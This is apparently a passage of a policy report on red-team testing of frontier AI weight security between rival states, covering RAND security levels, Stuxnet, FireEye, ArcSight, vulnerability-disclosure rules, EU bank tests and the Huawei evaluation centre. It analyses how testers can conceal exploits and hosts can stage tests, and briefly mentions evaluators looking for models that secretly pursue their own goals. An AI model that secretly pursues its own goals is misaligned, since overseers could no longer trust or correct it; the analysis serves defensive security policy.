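Of everything the attacking team learns, the names of the staff stay useful longest. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights, and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. These limits reduce the number of possible traitors, but they also give a foreign intelligence service a short list of people to target. At SL5, RAND wants the developer to protect executives and people who handle sensitive material, since they are obvious targets. A white-box team with an employee's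 login could hardly avoid learning who many of them are. Only replacing these people would make that knowledge useless, and few developers could replace 20 of their most trusted engineers after every test.

### Design documents

The rival gains the most from the documents that make a white-box test powerful. They cover the whole system, including the parts the testers had no time to attack, and they would remain useful to the rival until the host redesigned the system.

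At SL4, RAND wants developers to treat the details of at least the main parts of their weight security system as sensitive, storing the documents securely and discussing the system only in secure places. RAND recommends this even though it broadly accepts the principle, common among engineers, that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the keys. It warns developers to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying the system than its designers did, and it gives its own red teams the code.

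Secrecy gives the defender time, and some defences work only if the attacker does not know about them. At RAND's security level 3 (SL3), developers place honeypots, decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, and most employees don't know where they are. Many of RAND's experts doubt that honeypots work at all. At SL4, developers add monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Attackers at SL4 also have many zero-days, and a document listing which product protects which part of the system would let them choose the right one. RAND can reconcile giving testers full information with keeping it secret from everyone else because it assumes that the testers are on the developer's side.

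Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who favour cooperation between rivals, raise a similar concern about much milder checks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Inspectors in a data centre could gather detailed information about the hardware and its vulnerabilities, and even those who came only to certify how much computing power a site has might learn what security systems it uses. The paper still rates research on verification as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation, and says rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights as long as each developer's specific measures stay confidential. Its historical example fits this distinction, since in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union only the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which were simple enough to explain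 without giving away weapon secrets. A rival red team would need to know the specific measures that the paper says must stay confidential.

### Rehearsal

With good enough documents, a thief can build a copy of the target and practise on it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is an example of how useful this practice can be. Most of what the public knows about its development comes from unnamed officials and experts. The most detailed account, The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, reprints a 2012 New York Times article.

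According to that account, the United States and Israel first got a small program, called a beacon, into the plant's computers. It spent months mapping how the controllers connected to the centrifuges and reported the plant's "daily rhythms". The Americans then built a partial copy of Natanz with the same model of centrifuge, including some that Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. They spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not guess its purpose. After several false starts, the worm made the test centrifuges destroy themselves. Officials laid the wreckage of one on the conference table in the White House Situation Room before they sent the worm to Natanz.

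Israel ran tests on nearly identical machines at its Dimona nuclear complex, according to *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), a New York Times article reprinted in The Hindu. An American expert on nuclear intelligence told the reporters that the worm worked because the Israelis had tried it out.

In 2010 one version of Stuxnet took out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges Iran was then running. The Obama administration estimated that the whole campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this because enrichment had steadily recovered. The benefit of rehearsing the attack in a laboratory is clearer. The team could make mistakes there that might have exposed the operation at Natanz, and lose only a few old centrifuges.

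Practice matters a lot in a long operation because every step has to work. If a theft takes ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, it succeeds about 11% of the time. If practice raises each step's chance to 95%, the theft succeeds about 60% of the time. The attackers of Natanz needed months of spying, and some luck with Libya, before they could practise. The host of a white-box test would give the attacking team much of the same kind of information at the start.

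Stuxnet also has a link to security testing. In early 2008 Siemens, which made the controllers at Natanz, worked with the Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, to look for vulnerabilities in them. Siemens called this a routine effort to protect its products. The Hindu reported that it gave the laboratory the chance to identify holes that Stuxnet exploited a year later. The account doesn't prove that the laboratory passed them on, but Siemens could not rule it out. The cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency used to watch Natanz between visits also revealed the damage, showing the wreckage and the centrifuges that the Iranians had removed.

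### FireEye and ArcSight

In two later cases, a foreign state obtained the sort of material that a red team uses or collects. Neither case led to any publicly known harm, but such harm is hard to detect.

In December 2020 FireEye (2020), an American security company, announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen its red-team tools, the programs it used to test its customers' defences. The tools imitated the methods of known attackers and contained no zero-days. Because FireEye could not tell whether the thieves meant to use or publish them, it released more than 300 countermeasures, mostly ways of recognising the tools, according to the company's statement in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had received no reports of malicious use when it published *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), but the alert came out on the day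 of the announcement, so it doesn't cover later use. The thieves had entered through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software, and the known damage from that wider campaign came from the update, not from FireEye's tools.

FireEye could respond quickly because it knew exactly what it had lost. A host with a full log of a red team's actions would similarly know which tools the team had used, and could set its alarms to detect them. It couldn't do the same for what the team had learned about its buildings and staff.

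The Russian review of ArcSight is closer to a white-box test. ArcSight collects security alerts from across a network, and the Pentagon used it to monitor its own systems. Reuters reported in October 2017 that ArcSight's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), had let a Russian contractor with close ties to the military review the source code in 2016. The review was a condition for selling the product to the Russian state. Former American intelligence officials and independent experts told Reuters that it could help Russia find weaknesses and perhaps blind the Pentagon to an attack. HPE said that it had supervised the review at one of its sites outside Russia, that no code had left the premises and that the reviewers had found no back doors.

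No one who spoke to Reuters knew of a hack or act of espionage that the review had made possible. This is weak reassurance, because an agency that had found a way to evade ArcSight would save it for an important occasion, and the victim of a successful attack would have seen no alert. In 2018, without proof of harm, Congress passed a law that requires suppliers to tell the Pentagon if they have let certain foreign governments examine their products' code.

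### The case that the danger is small

Supporters of rival testing can reply that a capable rival already knows much of what a test would reveal, that the host fixes the weaknesses the team finds, and that the host also learns from the test. All three points have some force, but they apply much more in some cases than in others.

The rival already knows a lot before the test begins. RAND concluded in 2017 that any serious attacker could probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that, of the 2025 zero-days whose first users Google could identify, states were the first to use 12, including 7 first used by China. Commercial spyware suppliers were the first to use 15. A state that finds or buys such flaws every year gains little from one more exploit for a common product, but it is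 much less likely to have seen the plans of an isolated weight store.

| What the team learns | Would the rival know it already? | Does repair end its value? | Does the host learn it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a common product | Quite possibly | At the host, yes; elsewhere, only after others install the fix | Yes, if the team reports it |
| Exploit for a custom part | Probably not | Yes, if the team reports it | Yes, if the team reports it |
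| Access path | Perhaps some steps | Only for the steps the host repairs | Yes |
| Detection time | Only from earlier break-ins | Slowly | Yes |
| Habits and names of staff | In part, from spying | Habits partly, names no | Habits yes, names it knew |
| Design documents | Probably not, if well guarded | Only after a redesign | It wrote them |

The reply works well for exploits but fails for design documents. The rival probably doesn't have the documents already, and the host already understands them and can't patch them as it could a vulnerability. A black-box test would avoid giving the rival the documents, but a clean result would then be much weaker evidence that the weights are secure.

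The reply is also more convincing when the host's security is poor. If the rival already has a way in, it learns little from a test, while the host can close that path once it is reported. But such a host would gain a lot from almost any competent test, and it could get most of the same repairs by inviting its own intelligence agencies first. A rival's test therefore adds only what domestic testers would have missed, chiefly the rival's own methods. To teach the host those methods, the rival would have to reveal its best exploits, which it may later want to use against the host, so it has a strong reason to withhold them.

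## Why testers and hosts hold back

A commercial penetration tester is paid to report what it finds. A rival state's intelligence agency is also a real attacker outside the test. If it finds a way in, it may report it, or it may keep it secret because the weights are worth more to it than a safer host. The host knows this, and it has its own reasons to make the test easier to pass.

### Report the path or keep it

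A team that finds an access path can either report it so the host can close it or keep it secret for a later theft. Keeping it secret is worth *sV*, where *V* is the value of the weights to the rival and *s* is the chance that the path still works when the rival wants to use it.

Reporting is also worth something to the rival, because a third party might find the same path. Let *L* be the harm that a third party's theft would do to the rival, *q* the chance that such a theft would happen through this path, and *r* the chance that the host actually makes the repair. The rival does better by reporting when

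*rqL* > *sV*

In the table, *L* is 300 in arbitrary units. The two values of *s* are the chances that an exploit still works after a year if exploits last two years or one year on average. All the other inputs are illustrative.

| Case | *V* | *s* | *q* | *r* | Keeping is worth | Reporting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 1 | 61 | 30 |
| The rival already has a similar model | 30 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 1 | 18 | 30 |
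| Others are likely to find the path | 100 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 1 | 37 | 60 |
| Others are likely to find it, and the host makes only half its repairs | 100 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 37 | 30 |

In the starting case, the rival keeps the attack path secret, even though theft by a third party would hurt it three times as much as the weights would help it. Reporting becomes the better choice once the rival has little use for the weights, so mutual testing is lopsided when one state is ahead. The leader doesn't need the laggard's models, so it can report the flaws it finds in the laggard's security, but the laggard has the most to gain from keeping quiet.

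The third case changes two inputs together because they tend to move together. If many people are looking for flaws in the same product, a kept exploit stops working sooner and a third party is more likely to use it first. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that AI may be pushing common software in this direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

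However, flaws can remain after they are found. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos found 90 critical bugs and 141 important ones in Microsoft's SharePoint, faster than Microsoft could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. The US government has started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the disclosure and repair of flaws that AI finds, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's briefing. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises for the programme overblown. These efforts do little for the custom hardware around a weight store, so the most valuable flaws a rival finds are also the most likely to remain unfixed.

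The rival has options between reporting a flaw and keeping it secret. It can steal the weights first and report the attack path afterwards, when the path is less useful to it. It can also warn of a flaw without explaining it. American security agencies and the White House cyber office gave a warning of this kind on 2 December 2026, when they announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The NSA urged owners of classified systems to move to newer algorithms faster. Two days later, the government still had not named the weak algorithms, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

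A rival could similarly advise the host to replace its remote-access product without saying why. This would fix the host's problem and leave the rival with an exploit that still works everywhere else. But the host would have to trust the advice. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, although it has been the most useful source of technical information in this affair. A host would have more reason to suspect that a rival was steering it towards a product the rival could already break.

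### What a dishonest "nothing found" is worth

In the base case, 50 out of 100 hosts have an access path, and a test with a power of 0.8 finds it at 40 of them. Suppose the team reports 20 of these paths and conceals 20. Eighty hosts then receive a report of "nothing found": the 50 secure ones, the 10 where the team missed the path and the 20 where it concealed the path. A path exists at 30 of the 80, or about 38%, compared with 17% if the team is honest. An honest test with a power of 0.4 would also give 38%, because a host learns no more from a concealed finding than from a missed one.

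The rival knows more than it reports. It is certain that 20 of the 80 hosts have a path, and it estimates a 17% chance for each of the others. The 38% estimate applies to everyone who has only the report, including the host's own government and any other state that relies on the agreement. A host that believes the rival reported every path it found will put its own chance at 17% and may stop looking for a path.

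Real concealment would probably do more damage than this, because the rival would not choose at random which half to conceal. It would report the forgotten account it never needed and keep the path to the weight store secret. A few honest reports of minor flaws would also make its silence about the serious one more convincing.

### Exposing the tester's own tools

A rival that reports a path loses only that path. If it uses a zero-day during the test, it can lose much more, because the host can record the team's traffic and code and work out the flaw behind them. The host can then fix the flaw, tell the maker or use it against the rival's own networks. It can search its old logs for the same code, which might reveal earlier break-ins. It can also publish ways of recognising the tools, as FireEye did after its own were stolen. An agency that uses one exploit against dozens of targets would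 risk all those operations by using it in the test.

The agency will therefore be tempted not to use its best tools. If it holds them back, even an honestly reported test would give as little assurance against OC5 attackers as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects from commercial red teams.

The rival may learn more than it reports. If the design documents show that the host relies on a product for which the rival's agency holds a zero-day, the team has found a way in without using it.

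The host can reduce the problem by giving the team the access it would otherwise need a zero-day to get, such as a staff login or a machine behind the outer firewall. RAND's rule that each security layer needs its own test supports this approach. The team can then attack the inner layers without showing how it would get past the outer one, but the outer layer stays untested. The method works best for custom parts because an exploit for them has no other targets, so the rival loses nothing elsewhere by showing it. But these are also the exploits a thief would most want to keep secret.

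### What the host can stage or hide

A failed test could put the host in breach of the agreement and embarrass its government. The easiest way to avoid failure is to be unusually careful while the testers are there. A host that knows the test begins on Monday can double the night shift, warn its staff about strangers and install every outstanding update over the weekend. Suppose everyone starts with a 50% estimate that a path to the weights exists in ordinary weeks, and the team would have an 80% chance of finding it in an ordinary week but only 40% in this one. A clean result then leaves a 38% chance that the path exists. If the rival also conceals half of what it finds, the chance that it reports the path falls to 20%, and a clean result leaves a 44% chance that the path exists.

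Some of this preparation has lasting benefits. A host that deletes stray copies of the weights before a test, and doesn't restore them, is safer afterward, whereas the extra guards improve security only until the test ends.

Honeypots are harder to judge. RAND counts them among ordinary defences, and a thief would face them too, so a host can fairly leave them running during a test. But the host can also build decoys specifically for the testers. A fake weight store might convince the team that it has found a path to the weights, and the host could then discredit the team's report by showing that the file was worthless. A decoy behind a common commercial product might tempt the team to use a zero-day, which the host would record. A team that expects such traps will work more slowly and use simpler tools.

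In white-box testing, the host shares its security plans with the rival's testers and must choose whether to mark the decoys on them. If it marks them, the rival can avoid them in a later theft. If it doesn't, it has knowingly given the rival a false plan, and a rival that finds out will wonder what else is missing.

Hosts also know their weakest systems better than anyone and can keep testers away from them. *AI Security Priorities* reports that organisations frequently restrict what red teams may attack, and a host facing a rival has a credible excuse to do the same because it has real secrets to protect. Putting a tenth of its systems off-limits might hide half of the access paths.

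Both governments may be content with a weak test. The host gets a clean result, the rival keeps its exploits secret, and each can tell its public that the agreement is working.

### The American process

US agencies already have a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to tell a product's maker about a zero-day or keep it for intelligence, police or military use. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the agency that finds the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other members. These include the NSA, the CIA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Energy and State. Members have five days to describe how either choice would affect their operations, and they vote if they cannot agree.

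If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw. The 2017 charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

The government has claimed that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through this review. The only public figures are in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, and 10 of these had come up for review in earlier years, so the board had chosen to keep them. The page doesn't give the number kept. If the 90% claim held that year, the board kept four at most, but that number would exclude flaws that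 never reach the board. Agencies need not submit a flaw that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum. The intelligence community also doesn't record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched.

The process is also easy to change, because most of it is policy, not law. Jason Healey, a former cybersecurity strategist at CISA, told Zero Day he could imagine a default of keeping flaws secret unless there is a reason to disclose them. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process needs to change because AI is about to uncover a large number of flaws.

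Unless the agreement overrode it, the VEP would interfere with an American team's reporting of flaws to a Chinese developer it was testing. A zero-day in a widely used product would go before the board, which weighs the danger to American infrastructure and the public. The board would probably choose disclosure quite often, but the process directs the information to the product's maker, not to the Chinese host, and can take about two and a half weeks even when the members agree.

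A flaw in a component that only the Chinese developer uses endangers no American network, so the board would have little reason to disclose it, except for the fear that a third party would steal the model. If the red team had broken in with an exploit bought under a non-disclosure agreement, the flaw could skip the board's review, and the contract might forbid telling the host. Even if the red team promised to report everything, its own government might not authorise it to do so.

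### China's 2021 rule

Under China's rule, flaws reach the government much faster. Three Chinese authorities issued the rule in July 2021, and it came into force that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes its duties. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and must also arrange a repair and notify its users. A company that refuses to correct a breach of the rule faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The rule encourages outsiders who find a flaw to report it to the government but does not require them to.

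Other accounts describe a broader duty. For example, Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the rule covers all discovered vulnerabilities. Duan and Xie's account seems more reliable here because it separates the duties of product makers, network operators, researchers and everyone else. The difference is smaller in practice, because a company's own two-day deadline begins as soon as a researcher tells it about a flaw. Researchers can also get money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts for reporting to a national database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

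The more important dispute is over what the government does with the flaws. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to the US Congress by its commission on China, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes a similar finding by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concludes more cautiously, citing a Microsoft report, that fears of stockpiling "have likely been realised".

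Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* found signs of a formal process in which the ministry probably checks serious flaws for their usefulness in operations before China's national vulnerability database publishes them. However, Intrinsec's *China* (2024) tries to measure the effect of the 2021 rule and calls its impact "relativised", which suggests that the rule changed less than its critics feared. A rise in Chinese zero-day attacks after 2021 would not show that the rule was responsible, since Chinese hackers might have become better at finding flaws. Still, the rule gives the state early knowledge of flaws, and a cautious rival would assume that the state uses them.

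For a Chinese tester, the rule's limits on foreign disclosure matter more than the deadline. According to Duan and Xie, people who find undisclosed flaws may not share them with anyone overseas except the product's provider. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes the same ban. A Chinese security company testing an American AI developer could therefore report a flaw in the developer's own software. If the testers got in through a flaw in another manufacturer's router, the company could tell the manufacturer but not the developer who had invited the test. Unless Beijing wrote an exemption into the agreement, a complete report would be illegal for many of the paths that testers are likely to find.

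The rule also gives an American team a reason to be careful about what it reports to a Chinese host. If the flaw is in the Chinese developer's own product, the developer has to report it to the ministry within two days, when any American companies that use the same code may still be open to attack. The American team would want to warn those companies first, and the host's weights would remain exposed in the meantime.

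### Paying, surprising, seeding and recording

The host could pay for each finding. In the starting case, the payment would have to exceed 31 units, which is the rival's gain from keeping a finding instead of reporting it and nearly a third of the value of the weights. If the weights were worth only the training cost of Gemini Ultra, which RAND put at nearly $200 million, the host would have to pay more than $60 million for a single path. Small payments would bring in only the findings the rival didn't want to keep. Paying individual testers would cost less, but their own government would probably treat the money as a bribe.

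Surprise tests are a better way to deal with hosts that raise their security only for the test. The rival could start on any date within a year, and a host that kept extra guards on for the whole year would have actually improved its security. But a thief could take advantage of the uncertainty. Any intruder that year might be a tester, so the host would need a quick way to ask the rival whether an intrusion was part of the test. Each question would show the rival that the host had noticed something, and the rival could hide a theft by falsely answering yes.

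Seeded flaws, which the host plants to measure the power of a test, can also expose concealment. If a team with a power of 0.8 reports honestly, it will report 8 out of 10 seeds on average, and 4 or fewer less than 1% of the time. If it conceals half its findings, it will report about 4. Whether a low score comes from incompetence or concealment, the host can use 0.4 as the power in the formula, which again gives about 38%.

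Seeding works only if the team cannot tell the seeds from real flaws. Otherwise it will report every seed and keep the real path secret. If the team can't tell them apart, seeding also deters concealment, because any path it hides might be a seed. Let *g* be the share of its findings that are seeds and *P* the penalty for hiding one, such as losing the right to further tests. If the host could always prove the concealment, the team would do better to be honest when *gP* > (1 − *g*)(*sV* − *rqL*). In the starting case, *P* must exceed 124 units if one finding in five is a seed, but only 31 if half are.

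Convincing seeds (planted vulnerabilities) are hard to make because each must resemble a path to the real weights without endangering them if a thief finds it. The host also has a motive to plant easy ones, which would make a weak test look powerful. Even an honest team will miss some seeds, so one unreported seed doesn't prove that the team is withholding findings.

A recording of the whole attack would show whether the team had reached the seed. The host could require the team to work only on the host's machines, where it could log every command and every file opened. Testers who found a path by attacking would then have trouble denying it. But a tester who notices a flaw while reading the code can say nothing and write it down at home, and the logs won't show that.

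Recording also gives the host a complete copy of the rival's methods, which makes the rival more likely to bring weaker tools. Suppose recording stops all concealment but lowers the power of the test from 0.8 to 0.5. A clean result then leaves a 33% chance that a path exists, compared with 38% when the team used its best tools and hid half of what it found. That is a small gain for so much surveillance, and it would be larger only if the rival trusted whoever kept the recording.

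## Testing by neutral parties

A neutral tester has no use for the weights and is not saving exploits for a later theft, so it should be more willing than a rival to report what it finds. The host would still have to let skilled outsiders attack its most sensitive system, and the rival would have to trust findings from testers who are not its own.

### Setting up a neutral test

The two governments first have to agree on the testers, since a host choosing alone can pick a weak team and a rival choosing alone can pick one friendly to itself. Each side could strike names from a list, with the testers drawn at random from the rest. The host has an incentive to strike the strongest teams, so the list needs a minimum standard. Each candidate could first attack a practice network with planted flaws, and only teams that find enough of them would go on the list.

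Tools are a harder problem because a neutral team is unlikely to own many zero-days. The rival could lend the team some, but would probably withhold its best ones for the same reasons it would in its own tests. The host would again have to give the team the access that a zero-day would have provided, which would leave the outer layer untested.

The full findings should go to the host, which has to make the repairs, and the rival should learn only the result and the conditions of the test. If the rival learns immediately that the testers got in, it knows that a path to the weights currently exists, which is useful to a thief even without details. The agreement could give the host 60 days to make repairs before a retest, after which the rival would learn the results of both rounds. But during those 60 days, the rival would be relying on weights that the host and the testers knew to be exposed.

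### European bank tests

Large banks in the European Union already let outsiders attack their live systems under detailed rules from the European Central Bank. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides each test among several groups. A control team of a few bank employees manages the test without telling the blue team, which includes everyone else who defends the bank. An outside intelligence firm works out who might attack the bank and how, and the red team then carries out the attacks. A test manager from the supervising authority follows every stage and can refuse to recognise the test if there are signs of foul play.

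Authorities can adopt the framework voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes similar tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. Significant banks must hold one at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's notice *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). They must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must use outside testers for every third test, according to *DORA*, by the Austrian regulator FMA.

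The bank chooses its testers and checks their qualifications, but the authority can block the contract, including under national security law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. A red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The firm must supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct. It cannot work for an intelligence provider that is also helping to defend the bank.

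The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, so the smallest permitted team, three people, would put in 36 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 attacker, a standard operation by a leading state agency, has about 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 140 times as much work. The regulation partly makes up for this by letting the control team give "leg-ups", meaning information or access, to testers who are stuck. The ECB's framework suggests telling testers things that an advanced attacker could have discovered with more time and fewer ethical limits. For example, testers may not bribe, threaten or blackmail staff, but the bank can give them a login instead.

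The rules are also meant to prevent leaks. Everyone uses a code name for the bank. The contract must hold the testers to security standards at least as strict as the bank's own and require them to destroy the data they collect. After the test, the testers remove their malware and delete the passwords they obtained. They have four weeks to write a report for the control team, which passes it to the blue team and the test manager. The test manager can ask for a version without sensitive details, such as machine names and network addresses.

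Recognition across borders is the part most relevant to rival states. A bank with business in several EU countries would otherwise face a separate test in each, so one authority leads and the others can take part or observe. Observers receive the document that sets the scope, a summary of the test, the repair plan and a signed attestation. The repair plan lists each weakness, the proposed remedy and the expected completion date. EU authorities can share this plan because they trust one another, but a hostile intelligence agency could use it to decide which weakness to exploit first.

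A rival could therefore receive only the attestation. It gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any that the testers left out, the number of days of active attack and whether the bank used its own staff. A rival would need to know these and other conditions to judge the power of the test. But the attestation does not record whether the testers got in. The ECB's tests have no pass mark, and the framework describes them as snapshots meant to help the bank learn. Between rivals, the attestation would also need to state the result.

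The schedule is also too slow. The closing phase can take 18 weeks or longer after the attack ends. In the base case, a clean result from a test with a power of 0.5 leaves a 33% chance of an access path. If each month of changes has a 3% chance of opening a new one, as assumed earlier, the chance of an access path rises to about 41% by the time the attestation arrives and about 78% after three years, when the next test is due.

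### Three kinds of tester

A state agency from a third country, a commercial firm and a standing international team could each carry out the tests, but each has a different weakness.

| Tester | Skill | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third state's agency | Highest, but only a few states come near OC5 | Most of the skilled ones are close to one side | High, because it may want the weights itself |
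| Commercial firm | Good against criminals, limited against top states | Depends on its owners, customers and home government | Moderate; few people, but they change jobs |
| Standing international team | Modest at first, growing with experience | Best on paper, if both sides approve the staff | Grows with its size and its archive |

A third state's agency comes closest to the skill of a real attacker. But it is hard to find a state that can mount OC5 operations and is not close to either side. Inviting one in could also add a second thief, possibly with a stronger motive to steal the weights than the rival has. If the third state has no leading model of its own, it would gain a lot by keeping secret any path it found to the weights, and it may care less than the rival about what other thieves do with them.

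A commercial firm has a reputation to protect, but it must also follow its home government's laws. A Chinese firm, for example, would be subject to China's 2021 rule on reporting security flaws. Many of the best private testers learned their skills in intelligence agencies, so the other side would distrust them.

A standing team would get to know each host's systems over several years. This should make its tests more powerful, and it could check whether last year's repairs had lasted. It would also build up an archive of both sides' weaknesses, which intelligence services would want to obtain.

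The larger a testing team is, the more likely it is to include a spy. If each member has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign service, a team of three, the minimum under DORA, has a 3% chance of including at least one spy, and a team of 39 has a 32% chance. A team of 1,000, the size of a true OC5 operation, would almost certainly include one. Even if each person's chance were only 0.1%, the team's would be 63%. These numbers are illustrative, and a team can limit the damage by showing each member only part of the work, but a neutral team large enough to imitate a top state could not keep secrets well.

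### The Huawei centre

The best-documented body of this kind examined telecoms equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that sold widely to British phone networks. The British government worried about the risk, so in November 2010 the government and Huawei set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, but staff there needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months.

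The oversight board also included both sides. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, but did not judge the quality of the centre's technical work.

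The staff examined Huawei's products and source code. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of whole networks as British operators had set them up. The aim was to examine every relevant product at least every two years. When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) records that the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security in 2015–16. But the board's *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, gave "only limited assurance". The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) reported the verdict that July and noted how widely BT used Huawei's equipment in the core of its network.

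The NCSC described the centre's analysts as world-class, and thought they were finding more flaws partly because they had become more effective. The difficulties came from Huawei's products. Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the staff had to analyse the same product several times. They also had difficulty confirming that the source code they read matched the software running in the networks. By the end of 2019 they had confirmed a match for eight product builds, but each one took a special project and did not result from Huawei's normal build process.

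Repairs were unreliable as well. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that customers could reach directly. In fixing them, Huawei introduced another major flaw. Many products also ran an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support, and replacement began only 18 months after the problem was discovered. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects, which any attacker could exploit, and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

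The board offered even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood in Britain. The centre kept finding flaws, so it never produced anything like the clean result in the formula. A good tester can therefore leave its client less confident than before. If an AI developer had poor security, a neutral team would also keep finding flaws, and neither government could expect it to supply the reassurance that an agreement needs.

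The arrangement also depended on Huawei's cooperation. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) notes that in 2020 Huawei was late in fulfilling six of nine hardware requests, although the board thought this had not affected the work. A contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The United States had no part in the arrangement, but its sanctions on Huawei made the testers' job harder. The sanctions also applied to the centre, so Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that tighter sanctions would prevent it from giving enough assurance about them.

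Huawei also took a risk by letting people cleared by a foreign intelligence agency read the code of products it sold all over the world. In rare cases, as in 2019, the centre told the NCSC, GCHQ's cyber security arm, about a flaw before it gave Huawei the details, so that British networks could protect themselves first. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that GCHQ knew about an unrepaired flaw before the manufacturer had the details. The board's reports give no sign that anyone misused such a flaw. Huawei accepted the risk to sell to British operators, and an AI host would need a similarly good reason to accept it.

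### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI developers already give outsiders some access, mostly to find out what their models can do. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue goals of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. These groups do not try to steal the models, but they have had to solve some of the same problems a neutral red team would face.

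*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, draws on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. It lists seven risks of outside access, including model theft, stolen logins and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Developers restrict access because of such risks, and evaluators then lack the information they need. The paper recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. This helps control a red team's logins, but testers will still remember what they learned after their access ends.

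*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more thorough audits, in which independent auditors would check how well a company protects its models from theft, along with three other kinds of risk. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. Particularly sensitive material would stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team could read it. The paper also sets out the four-grade scheme mentioned earlier. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top grade, which is not yet feasible. Two rival states would need that grade, because each would assume that the other was trying to deceive it.

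The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the nearest thing to an official requirement for independent testing. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires developers of the most capable models to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including dishonest insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. It lists independent external security reviews and red-teaming among the ways to check that the defences work. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

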